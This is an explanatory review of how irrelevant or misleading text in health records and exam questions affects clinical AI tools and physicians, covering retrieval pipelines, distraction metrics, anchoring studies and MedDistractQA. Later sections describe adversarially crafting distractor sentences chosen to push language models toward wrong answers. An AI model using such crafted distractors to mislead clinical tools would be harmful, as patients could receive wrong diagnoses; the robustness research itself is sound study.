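# Distracting record content and retrieval-augmented AI in clinical decision support

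## How chart text reaches a clinical AI tool and how distraction is measured

Clinical AI tools answer questions about a patient from the text of notes in the electronic health record, laboratory and imaging reports, and sometimes guidelines or research papers. Many run on large language models, and a growing number of hospitals have put such a tool inside the record system. Over eleven months, 2,635 people at Duke University's health system gave 80,465 tasks to one such chart assistant, Scout (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

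Much of what these tools read is irrelevant to the question, and some of it is outdated or wrong. Distracting content is text in the record or the prompt that should not change the answer but may. Physicians have trouble with it too. They tend to hold to one piece of information, often the first, and adjust too little to the rest, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives an example of how a language model can misread a chart. A cancer patient repeatedly asks whether the tumour has come back. The clinician does not think it has, and writes "local recurrence unlikely" in the note, mainly for colleagues who will hear the same question. A language model that later summarises the chart may take the phrase for a diagnosis still under consideration and list recurrence as a possibility. The next doctor then has to decide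 whether to order a scan for a recurrence that the first clinician did not suspect.

To test the mechanism, Liu and colleagues took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical-care records, and had one model write an unconfirmed diagnosis into an existing note. Other models then read the whole record and drafted the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. They repeated the planted diagnosis in a minority of admissions, almost always as "possible", and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of the comparisons. The error is harder to spot when the diagnosis is repeated as possible than when it is stated as confirmed.

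Distraction is a different failing from poor diagnostic reasoning, and the best systems now diagnose very well. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The program directs a language model to work through a case as a panel of physicians would, asking questions and ordering tests before committing to a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the program scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked without specialist colleagues, and every case was a simulation.

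In an interview in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted this kind of test with multiple-choice exams: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." That is true, but the simulated patients are tidy in another way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up in an earlier version of the study. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and discloses a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. It does not interpret results or offer a diagnostic impression. If the diagnostician orders a test missing from the published case, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the rest. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and agreed after discussion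 that none had leaked the diagnosis.

A diagnostician in this simulation can still collect an irrelevant finding by asking for one, but it never encounters another doctor's mistaken impression, a four-year-old suspicion that nobody removed, or the same paragraph pasted into nine notes. The 83% score measures reasoning from clean input, which charts seldom provide.

### From the chart to the prompt

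Some distracting content is already in the record before any search begins. Clinicians copy text from older notes into new ones, sometimes without checking it. Software also adds errors. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in the output of three AI scribes, programs that draft a note from the recorded consultation. It found that two of them documented examination findings for telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient. To a later reader, human or machine, these findings look like ordinary clinical observations.

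The simplest way to give a model a patient's notes is to load them whole, newest first, until the prompt is full. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used this method as one of their baselines, with records from 68 Stanford patients. The median patient had 400 notes and the largest record had 9,319, so for some patients even the largest prompt leaves out older notes. The notes that do fit are not filtered for relevance. In one case, the model was asked about the latest urinary infection of a patient who had come in with a kidney infection. It merged separate admissions and missed the culture report, which was in the prompt, so its answer named neither the bacterium nor the drugs that would work against it. Cahoon and colleagues attribute the error to duplicated text and unclear dates.

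A time limit reduces the amount of chart text that reaches the tool. Scout's users can choose a date range, which used to include the option of the whole record. Duke phased that option out between May and July 2026 and replaced it with a two-year window. (The median all-time task cost $1.51 in model fees, against $0.13 for a 30-day window.) A time limit usefully excludes a ten-year-old suspicion, but it also excludes the ten-year-old biopsy that disproved it. If clinicians have copied the suspicion forward into last year's notes, the window keeps the suspicion and drops the biopsy.

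The alternative to loading everything is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the language model the passages it finds, along with the question. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) describes a typical version. Its collections held medical guidelines, research abstracts and reference pages, but the steps are much the same for a chart.

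**Splitting.** The program cuts each document into chunks, here of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and neighbouring chunks overlap by 100 tokens. Cutting can separate a statement from its context. If the heading "Family history" ends up in one chunk and "ovarian cancer at 52" in the next, the second chunk seems to describe the patient. The overlap prevents this only if the heading falls within the last 100 tokens of the first chunk. Later chunks of a long note can also lose the date and author given at the top, unless the program attaches them to every chunk.

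**Indexing.** An embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, and a database stores these lists for fast comparison. Passages about roughly the same thing get similar lists, so "pulmonary embolism confirmed" and "pulmonary embolism excluded" will probably have similar lists even though they report opposite findings.

Keyword search, usually done with BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. It finds exact drug names and rare terms, but it also returns notes that mention a disease only to rule it out or to record that the patient's mother had it. Search by meaning compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and of each passage. It can match "short of breath" to "dyspnoea", but it also returns passages on related topics. Sivakumar and colleagues ran both searches and merged the rankings. A passage scores more the higher it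 ranks on either list, and its total score determines its place in the final order.

Only the top-ranked passages go to the model. Sivakumar and colleagues passed on three chunks, while the meaning-based search in the Stanford test passed on up to 50 documents, about 50,000 tokens. With only three places, three copies of a paragraph containing an unconfirmed diagnosis can fill them all, and a negative scan ranked fourth never reaches the model. In the best RAG-X pipeline, 22% of the retrieved evidence was redundant, even though the sources were edited reference documents. With 50 places, the scan probably gets in, along with a lot of unnecessary text. In both cases, the ranking score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true or still current.

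In the answering step, the program places the selected passages in the prompt and the model writes its reply. Sivakumar and colleagues built their method to distinguish mistakes at this step from mistakes in the search. For each question, they checked whether any retrieved passage contained the correct answer and whether the reply kept to the passages. In some cases the search had succeeded but the model did not use the result. They classed 33.9% of responses as "lucky guesses", in which the search had failed and the reply relied on the useless passages or on what the model had learned in training. Counting right answers does not separate these responses from answers based on evidence.

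Some newer tools search the record several times. Scout's model can look through notes, laboratory results, medications, pathology and imaging in multiple steps, using what it has found to decide where to look next. This helps when the answer lies in several places, but a misleading passage in the first results can, at least in principle, steer every later search. Scout links each claim in its answer to the source note or data point, and in an earlier trial, reviewers who checked 187 of its claims found none that were fabricated. That is less reassuring about an old diagnosis that nobody confirmed, because the link will lead to a real note in which a clinician recorded it.

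Even so, retrieval usually helps. On 59 questions about US screening and prevention guidelines, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, got 35% right with no documents, 54% with the entire guideline in the prompt and 71% with three retrieved chunks. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 50% with no documents, 47% with the entire guideline and 54% with the chunks. The three-point drop is about two questions, so it may be chance, but the entire guideline did not improve this model's score even though it contained the answers.

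### Irrelevant content, weak clues and misleading content

Experiments on distraction add very different things to a case, and the results make little sense until one sorts them.

Content is irrelevant if it has no bearing on the case. If a woman has pneumonia and her notes mention her brother-in-law's kidney stones, the right response is to ignore the kidney stones. Relevance depends on the question, so a mother's breast cancer is relevant to a patient's breast lump but not to a sprained ankle.

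A weak clue is a true detail that brings a rarer disease to mind without making it the most probable one. Suppose the woman with pneumonia keeps parrots, which can carry psittacosis, a bacterial infection that causes pneumonia. If psittacosis accounted for one in a thousand cases of pneumonia and keeping parrots made it twenty times as likely (both figures are invented), her chance of having it would be about 2%. A good diagnostician would rank psittacosis higher because of the parrots, perhaps ask whether the birds have been ill, and still name an ordinary pneumonia as the most probable diagnosis. Ignoring the parrots would also be a mistake, though a smaller one than naming psittacosis as the most probable diagnosis.

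Misleading content is a false, outdated or unsupported statement that points towards a wrong answer. For example, the record of a man breathless from heart failure may list "history of pulmonary embolism" because a doctor once suspected a clot during an emergency visit, even though the scan found none. The right response is to check the entry against the rest of the record, but the tool can do this only if the prompt includes the scan report. Without that report, a careful physician would also believe the entry.

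The recurrence example involves both distracting and misleading content. "Local recurrence unlikely" accurately recorded what the clinician thought. Once a model has rewritten it as a possible recurrence and someone has saved the summary to the chart, the chart contains an unsupported statement that is misleading content for the next tool that reads it.

Pooling all of these into one "distraction rate" gives a number that depends mostly on the mix of added text. A model might change 2% of its correct answers when the added text is irrelevant and 40% when it is misleading. Its pooled rate would be about 6% on a test with nine irrelevant additions for every misleading one, and about 36% if those proportions were reversed. The pooled rate would also combine different kinds of failure. A model that changes its answer because of a brother-in-law's kidney stones has made an error that no reader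 should make, but one that accepts a false entry in the history may have done what most doctors would do with the same page.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and uptake

Researchers report the effect of distracting content in at least three ways, and it can look mild or alarming in the same experiment depending on which one they use.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The experimenter then adds a sentence to each question suggesting a particular wrong answer, and asks again. Of the 80 correct answers, 24 become wrong, including 20 that match the suggested answer. Of the 20 initially wrong answers, 4 become correct.

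| | Right after the addition | Wrong after the addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 56 | 24 (20 to the suggested answer) | 80 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The accuracy drop is the decrease, in percentage points, in the share of correct answers after the addition. Accuracy went from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 points.

The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, here 24 of 80, or 30%. Some papers call it the attack success rate, a term from computer security. The flip rate is higher than the drop here because it leaves out the four answers that improved and divides by 80 instead of 100. If a model had more wrong answers to start with, 24 answers could improve while another 24 got worse. The drop would then be zero, but the flip rate would show that the model was unstable.

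Uptake is how often the reader chooses the wrong answer that the added content suggests. Of the 80 initially correct answers, 20 changed to the suggested one, an uptake of 25%. Over all 100 questions, uptake could be between 20% and 36%, because some of the 16 answers that were wrong both times may also have matched the suggested answer. Uptake should therefore be reported with its denominator.

Uptake distinguishes following a suggestion from being confused by it. If each question had four options and the added sentence had only confused the model, about a third of the 24 new errors, or eight, would have matched the suggested answer by chance, but 20 did. The measure usually does not apply to irrelevant content, because a detail such as a brother-in-law's kidney stones does not point to any answer.

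Starting accuracy matters when comparing models. A drop from 90% to 80% and a drop from 40% to 30% are both 10 points. But if no wrong answers became correct, the flip rates (the share of initially correct answers that became wrong) are 11% and 25%.

Each of these measures also needs a control, because language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. If asking again without the added sentence would have turned 4 of the 80 correct answers wrong, then about 5 points of the 30% flip rate are not due to that sentence. The control matters even more when the model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of options. Liu and colleagues had a model reword a passage of the chart, then made a second copy that differed only in the planted diagnosis. They counted an admission only if the diagnosis appeared in the second copy's summary but not the first's. Without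 that comparison, a diagnosis the model would have included anyway would have counted as distraction.

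## How physicians are misled by what the record says

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied whether a few words in a chart could change what physicians did. They examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments of the US Veterans Affairs health system between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with heart failure who had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, which needs different treatment and can kill.

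A triage nurse records the reason for the visit before a physician sees the patient. All patients in the study already had heart failure listed in their records, and the nurse usually wrote something like "shortness of breath". In 4,392 visits (4.1%), the nurse also mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF", the common abbreviations for the symptom and the disease. The mention added no new diagnosis, but physicians tested these patients for a clot less often and later than the others.

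| | Triage note named heart failure | Triage note did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min |
| Share given a BNP test (a blood test for heart failure) | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, visit included | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points, compatible with zero |

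These figures compare visits to the same physician. They also adjust for age, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery, heart rate, oxygen level, recent admissions for heart failure and several other things that might affect the decision to test.

One objection is that a triage nurse may write "CHF" because the patient seems to have worsening heart failure, so a physician who then orders fewer clot tests is making sensible use of the nurse's judgement. The raw data give this some support. Patients labelled "CHF" had been in hospital for heart failure more often in the previous year, and fewer of them had a fast heart rate (13.7% against 21.2%) or low oxygen, both possible signs of a clot.

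The last row of the table addresses that objection. If the label had picked out patients whose breathlessness came from the heart, fewer of them should have had clots. But over the next 30 days, physicians diagnosed clots in about the same share of both groups. They had tested the labelled patients a third less often even though, as far as anyone can tell, the risk was the same. The estimate is imprecise, and clots could have been about a fifth rarer among the labelled patients, but that would not readily explain a third fewer tests.

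In the raw counts, testing found roughly one clot for every 180 patients tested in the labelled group, compared with one for every 60 in the other group. This also suggests that physicians were not skipping only the least promising tests, since that should have made the rate higher in the labelled group.

That comparison rests on very few patients, though. Of the 43 clots diagnosed within a month of the labelled visits, physicians found two during the visit. At the other group's rate, they would have found about nine. Chance would not often produce so large a difference, but it amounts to about seven patients in eight years.

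The 30-day figure is also an imperfect measure of who had a clot at triage. Ly and colleagues assume that a clot present at the visit would keep causing breathlessness until someone found it. Even without the label, emergency physicians found only 231 of the 1,081 clots diagnosed within 30 days. Some of the rest may have formed after the visit, for instance while the patient lay in a hospital bed. The count also leaves out patients who died of an undiagnosed clot.

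The data also cannot show that the physicians were reacting to the written note. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the physician too. The physician would still be anchoring on early information, but would have heard it from the patient. Ly and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and that anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis. Their patients were 72 years old on average, and almost all were men.

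### Adding the distracting detail on purpose

Unlike Ly and colleagues, who used existing triage notes, Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues in Rotterdam work with written cases, in which they can add or remove a detail. They study "salient distracting features", findings that catch a physician's attention because they strongly suggest one disease, although the patient has another. In one example, a patient with muscle weakness takes pravastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle. The physician thinks of the drug at once and may miss the overactive thyroid causing the weakness.

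In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012) examined errors from an earlier experiment, in which 34 internal medicine residents (doctors training in that specialty) had each diagnosed four cases as quickly as they could. Five experienced internists then listed the distracting features in every case and the wrong diagnoses that these might trigger. Of the residents' 136 quick diagnoses, 53 were entirely wrong, and 29 of those were diagnoses that the internists had linked to a distracting feature. This suggests that the features misled the residents, but a resident might have given the same wrong answer without the feature. The researchers concede that only an experiment could show cause and effect.

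In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) gave 72 residents 12 cases, six simple and six complex. Each case had one version without a distracting feature, one with the feature near the beginning, and one with it near the end. Every resident saw each case once, with four cases in each version.

One of the patients had stomach cancer. The distracting versions of his case added that he smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for osteoarthritis and had a father with a stomach ulcer. Some residents diagnosed a peptic ulcer. They were right to consider one, since the added details make it more likely, but they settled on it even though the rest of the case pointed to cancer. Such details resemble weak clues, except that they suggest a common disease.

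On the complex cases, residents made the correct diagnosis 43% of the time without the distracting feature, 18% of the time when it appeared near the beginning, and 36% of the time when it appeared near the end. The paper reports that a late feature had no effect on performance.

The early feature therefore lowered accuracy by 25 points. The experiment has no flip rate, because nobody can diagnose the same case afresh twice. But if the feature never helped anyone, the residents lost about 58% of the correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), who later gave the same cases to ChatGPT, report in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* that the residents also more often gave the wrong diagnosis that the feature suggested.

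The claim that a late feature does no harm is less certain. Schmidt and colleagues found that residents' accuracy, averaged over simple and complex cases, was 54% without the feature, 39% when it appeared early and 44% when it appeared late. The original analysis did not count the loss of ten percentage points with a late feature as an effect, but that is a large difference to disregard.

The cases were also hard for these fairly junior doctors, who missed more than half of the complex ones even without a distraction, and the experimenters had chosen details they expected to mislead. A well-chosen detail near the top of a difficult case can have a 25-point effect, but most details in a real chart will have a much smaller one.

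Details that point less directly to a diagnosis can still influence it. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) added symptoms to written cases. The symptoms were typical of a certain disease but did not help distinguish it from the alternatives. The odds that the 55 residents would diagnose that disease nearly tripled (odds ratio 2.83).

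Experimenters do not always succeed in inducing biases of this general sort. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), Staal, Alsma and colleagues, including Mamede, tried to induce availability bias, the tendency to diagnose whatever comes to mind most easily, often because of a recent patient. They could not reproduce the clear effect that an earlier study by Mamede's group had found. The 2014 experiment tested a different bias, but its methods were related, which is a reason for other researchers to try to replicate its 25-point drop.

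### How often reviewers blame anchoring

Neither kind of study can measure how many real diagnostic errors come from anchoring, so researchers have reviewed cases that went wrong and tried to work out why.

Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, reviewed 30 diagnostic errors from two Canadian emergency departments. Colleagues had referred each case to the department's clinical chief. The physician involved then agreed to a long, guided discussion of his or her thinking, and the reviewers compared the account with published definitions of biases. They counted 168 instances of bias, an average of between five and six per case. Anchoring was the most common, appearing in 16 of the 30 cases. It also tended to come first, before the physician had begun to look for supporting evidence or had stopped looking altogether.

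Croskerry and Campbell excluded patients who had come from another hospital or department, or whom the same emergency department had seen recently. This kept the cases comparable, but it matters for the question of misleading charts because those are the patients who arrive with someone else's diagnosis already in their chart.

Counts from different reviews are hard to compare. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) covered 16 articles on bias in critical care, three of which reported anchoring. One of the three used a registry of patients who went from the emergency department to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 48 hours. Anchoring was the most prominent bias among that registry's misdiagnoses from 2019. But three in 16 is a share of articles and doesn't show how many patients anchoring affected.

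Malpractice claims involve real harm and are extensively documented. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023) read summaries of 238 closed claims that a US insurer had categorized under both diagnosis and electronic records. Two physicians confirmed 199 as diagnostic and judged that the record system might have contributed to 122 of them, or 61%. The insurer's coders had already linked all 238 claims to the record system, so this percentage can't be applied to malpractice claims in general.

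Krevat and colleagues sorted errors by where in the diagnostic process they happened and did not look for anchoring. In 112 of the 122 claims, someone ordered the wrong test or none, failed to carry out a test, or misread the result. Only 26 involved an error in how the physician weighed the findings, and eight included a documentation error. If a physician believed an outdated diagnosis in the chart and so never ordered a scan, the case could be counted as an ordering error. The claims show that record systems play a part in some missed diagnoses, but they cannot show how often the content of the notes was at fault.

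The labels themselves are a larger problem, because nobody can observe a bias directly. Croskerry and Campbell call all their labels "probable" for this reason. A reviewer infers the bias from what the physician did, usually after learning that the diagnosis was wrong.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether knowing how a case turned out affects the biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a colleague working through a case and tick the biases they saw on a list. The physicians ticked 1.75 biases on average in the half of the cases whose ending implied that the colleague had been right, and 3.45 in the half whose ending implied that the colleague had been wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores for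 individual biases ran from 0.000 to 0.044. The physicians were not novices, as Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so agreement might be better on clearer ones.

Croskerry and Campbell reply by distinguishing hindsight from hindsight bias. They argue that people learn from mistakes by looking back, and that a careful reviewer with good information can do so without distorting what happened. They also had the clinician's own account, which Zwaan's physicians lacked, although that clinician knew the outcome too.

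Even a fair reviewer would have trouble judging from these 30 cases whether anchoring causes errors, because all 30 were errors. Physicians form an impression early in most cases and often keep it, and much of the time it is correct. If reviewers would also have found anchoring in half of a comparable set of correct diagnoses, finding it in 16 of 30 errors would not be evidence that it caused them. Croskerry and Campbell had no such comparison set. Ly and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting visits according to what the nurse wrote, before anyone knew who had a clot.

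### Bias or missing knowledge

Croskerry and Campbell found a definite gap in medical knowledge in only five of their 30 cases. One resident thought that a normal chest X-ray ruled out a pulmonary embolism. An emergency physician did not know that prolonged vomiting can cause a rash of tiny red spots on the head and neck, and attributed it to a meningococcal infection. In the other cases, Croskerry and Campbell judged that the physicians knew enough to make the diagnosis but that biases kept them from using that knowledge. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University, has long argued that medical schools should therefore teach how thinking goes wrong as well as what diseases look like.

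He and Campbell also distrust experiments with written cases, because a physician at a screen is not tired, rushed or looking after several other patients. Fatigue appeared in seven of their 30 cases.

Geoffrey Norman, one of Zwaan's co-authors, is among those who put more weight on knowledge. On this view, experienced physicians normally work from a quick first guess, and this serves them well. To notice that the guess is wrong, a physician has to know which findings fit the disease and which do not. A physician without that knowledge can slow down, worry about bias and reconsider the case, and still reach the same wrong answer.

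If physicians are misled mainly because they think too hastily, those who take longer should be better at resisting a distracting detail. If the main problem is missing knowledge, the physicians who resist it should be those who know the diseases better, even if they take no longer than anyone else.

Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, studied 68 residents. They first asked which findings distinguish each of six diseases from similar-looking diseases, then split the residents into higher- and lower-scoring groups. A week later, each resident diagnosed one case of each disease, three with an early distracting feature and three without.

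Higher- and lower-scoring residents did about equally well on the plain cases, but the higher-scoring residents gave the suggested wrong diagnosis less often on the distracting ones. Overall, residents spent longer on the distracting cases and felt less sure of their answers, so they seem to have sensed a problem. But the two groups did not differ in time or confidence.

This result favours the knowledge account, with the reservation that nobody assigned the knowledge at random. Residents who know more about look-alike diseases may differ in other ways, though a general difference in ability should have shown up on the plain cases as well. (An earlier trial had assigned it: Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, taught residents to tell similar diseases apart, because training them to reason better had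 largely failed.)

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define a lack of knowledge. Croskerry and Campbell recorded a gap when a physician was unaware of a fact, such as the limits of a chest X-ray. The 2024 experiment measured finer knowledge. A resident may be able to describe both stomach cancer and peptic ulcer but be vague about which findings distinguish them. In a review interview, that resident would seem to have had the knowledge but failed to apply it, and the reviewer would probably record "anchoring". The figure of five in 30 therefore probably underestimates the share of cases in which better knowledge would have helped.

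Missing knowledge cannot explain everything, however. Ly and colleagues compared each physician's decisions across visits and found that the same physician tested for clots less often when the note named heart failure. The physician presumably knew as much about clots at one visit as at another, so something about the visit changed the decision, whether it was the label or what the patient said. Knowledge may still determine how easily a physician recovers from a misleading start.

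### Anchoring or confirmation bias

Researchers also disagree about what to call the effect. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that researchers running experiments with written cases have been confusing the two biases.

In the original psychological sense, an anchor can be unrelated to the question, and even a random number can pull an estimate towards it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea one already has, and to discount evidence against it. Anchoring affects how much weight a person gives the first piece of information, while confirmation bias affects what they do afterwards, including which questions they ask and which tests they order.

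In a 2025 Spanish experiment, physicians became more likely to make a serious diagnosis when a patient suggested it. The experimenters called this anchoring. Martínez and Martínez accept the result but reject that label, because a suggested disease is a meaningful hint and may have led the physicians to look for supporting evidence. The experimenters had not asked what the physicians suspected beforehand, so they could not tell whether the suggestion had shifted an existing opinion or introduced a new one. The same criticism applies to the Rotterdam experiments, since a history of painkiller use and a father's ulcer also point to a disease.

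Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups. Half of the physicians would get a hint about a disease, and half a neutral remark such as "you are the 47th patient today". Within each half, some would write down their suspicions before the cue and some after it. A fifth group would get no cue. The researchers would also record which tests the physicians ordered, because ordering only tests that could support the suggested disease is a fairly direct sign of confirmation bias.

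The design is reasonable, but we may not learn much from the neutral half. A stray number can pull a numerical estimate up or down, but "47th patient" has no obvious way to pull anyone towards pancreatitis. If it had no effect, that would hardly show that anchoring plays no part in diagnosis. Anchors in medicine usually carry some meaning. Welsh, Copp and Breyer gave 124 medical providers and trainees scenarios that included an earlier assessment, and the participants' estimates stayed close to it. They stayed closer when the assessment came from someone with more expertise, which is sensible because a colleague's opinion, unlike a random number, can be informative.

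Other writers define the two biases differently. Cunningham, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying cognitive bias in the diagnostic process for frontline clinicians and educators*, classify anchoring as a form of confirmation bias. The 2024 Rotterdam paper uses "anchoring" for sticking with a wrong diagnosis that an early feature suggested, despite later evidence against it, which combines parts of both biases. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that the physicians in Zwaan's study could not agree on what they were seeing.

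The emergency data are consistent with either anchoring or confirmation bias. Physicians who saw "CHF" (congestive heart failure) in the triage note ordered more BNP tests, which look for heart failure, and fewer tests for clots. Martínez and Martínez would take this imbalance as a sign of confirmation bias, but a low BNP result can also count against heart failure, so ordering one isn't purely a search for supporting evidence. In the 2014 experiment, however, the same detail was more harmful near the beginning of a complex case than near the end. If only its meaning mattered, its position should have made little difference.

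The distinction affects how record systems should be designed. Ly and colleagues suggest showing physicians the patient's symptoms first instead of a diagnosis. This should help if physicians are misled by what they read first. If they try to confirm any disease the record names, moving the name further down the page will only delay the problem. Electronic records currently put triage categories, referral reasons and earlier diagnoses where physicians see them at once, and according to Martínez and Martínez, nobody has yet established which of the two effects this has.

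## Exam questions with irrelevant sentences or retrieved passages added

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without an extra sentence and see whether the answer changes, because the first attempt does not affect the second. They mostly use exam questions, which have agreed answers, so a program can mark thousands of responses.

In April 2025, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues introduced MedDistractQA, an early test of this kind, in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. They built it from MedQA, which contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o take a medical term from a wrong option and write a sentence using it in a way that had no bearing on the patient. In the "nonliteral" version, the term became a joke or a figure of speech, or the patient's zodiac sign was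 Cancer. In the "bystander" version, the illness affected a person or animal other than the patient, such as a relative, a friend or an aunt's fish.

One question describes a six-year-old boy with red, cloudy urine and two days of painful, frequent urination, and asks which features the responsible virus has. The likely cause is adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA. A wrong option mentions single-stranded DNA, so in the added sentence the patient jokes that the plot of his favourite mystery novel is as twisted as a single-stranded DNA. When GPT-4o answered this version, it called the joke a crucial hint in its written reasoning. It acknowledged that parvovirus, which has single-stranded DNA, does not typically cause urinary infections, but still chose the single-stranded option.

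The word "hint" suggests one reason for the error. Exam writers seldom include a detail for no purpose, so a candidate may reasonably suspect that an odd sentence is a clue. A model trained on many exam questions may have learned the same habit. If so, part of the effect comes from the exam format and would be weaker in a chart, where nobody expects every sentence to matter. MedDistractQA cannot measure how large that part is.

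The average accuracy drops, in percentage points, depended heavily on the type of model. (Anyone can download and run an open model, while a proprietary one is available only through its maker.)

| | Proprietary models | General open models | Medical open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke or figure of speech | 3.8 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Someone else's illness | 3.7 | 10.6 | 9.0 |

Individual models lost between 1.3 and 17.9 points with the irrelevant sentences added. Models that did better on the original questions generally lost less, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, two leading models of early 2025, were among the most robust. Extra training on medical text made no consistent difference. Of two medical models built on the same version of Llama, only one was more robust to the added sentences than the original model.

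Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with three small open models. Adding such an instruction to the prompt changed these models' accuracy on MedDistractQA by between −1.1 and +0.5 points.

Vishwanath's group then repeated the nonliteral test in their own specialty. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), they gave 28 models 2,904 questions that US residents use to prepare for the neurosurgery board exam. The extra sentences lowered scores by 1.4 to 6.7 points for proprietary models and 5.6 to 20.4 points for general open models. Six models passed on the original questions, but one of them failed with the extra sentences.

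The neurosurgery results show that the effect is not limited to MedQA, but they are not an independent check because the same team used the same method and the same model to write the added sentences. Hong and colleagues, at a different university, found that nine open models lost 7 to 13 points on MedDistractQA, which fits the original figures well.

Neither of the first two tests included a harmless extra sentence as a control, so any added text might have caused the models' errors. Hong and colleagues' own, harder test makes that unlikely. They had a model write eight sentences for each wrong option, discarded the unsuitable ones, and kept the sentence that pushed a reference model furthest towards a wrong answer. The nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on these questions. They also chose the wrong option the sentence favoured 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before, which suggests that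 they were following the sentence and not merely confused by it.

The difference between the two tests is also a reason to be cautious about quoting any single rate. Both added one irrelevant sentence per question, and two doctoral students who checked 100 of the harder questions found none in which the sentence changed the correct answer. The loss more than doubled for most models because the experimenters had searched for the most damaging sentence. Ordinary notes contain many irrelevant remarks, but nobody has selected them to be misleading.

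### Whether the models lack a way to filter

In the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, adding a sentence built around a wrong option lowered proprietary models' scores by four points on average, and the best of them lost less. The drop should have been larger if these models had no means of filtering out irrelevant information. This makes it hard to accept, as a general statement, the paper's conclusion that language models "natively lack the logical mechanisms" for telling relevant clinical information from irrelevant.

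A small loss in accuracy, however, may reflect medical knowledge rather than good filtering. A model that can already identify the virus that causes bloody urine in children has little need for a hint, so the joke is less likely to influence it. In the similar dispute about physicians, one side attributes resistance to a distracting detail to knowledge of the diseases. The link between baseline accuracy and robustness is compatible with either explanation. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that the advantage of proprietary models may come from better baseline performance rather than anything designed to resist distraction.

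Hong and colleagues examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent text, in four small open models. They ran each sentence of a case through the model separately from the rest of the case and measured how similar the two representations were. When an added sentence had changed a model's answer from right to wrong, that sentence was the least similar to the rest of its case 78% to 93% of the time. The hidden states therefore usually distinguished the added sentence from the rest of the case, even when it had misled the model.

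In another experiment, the researchers stopped the models from using the added sentence by blocking the connections through which later words draw on it. Average accuracy on the harder test rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, about what the same models scored on the original questions. In one case, the added sentence said that an aunt's parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers, and a wrong option was "teardrop cells". In its reasoning, the model described the parrot as a red herring, but then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells.

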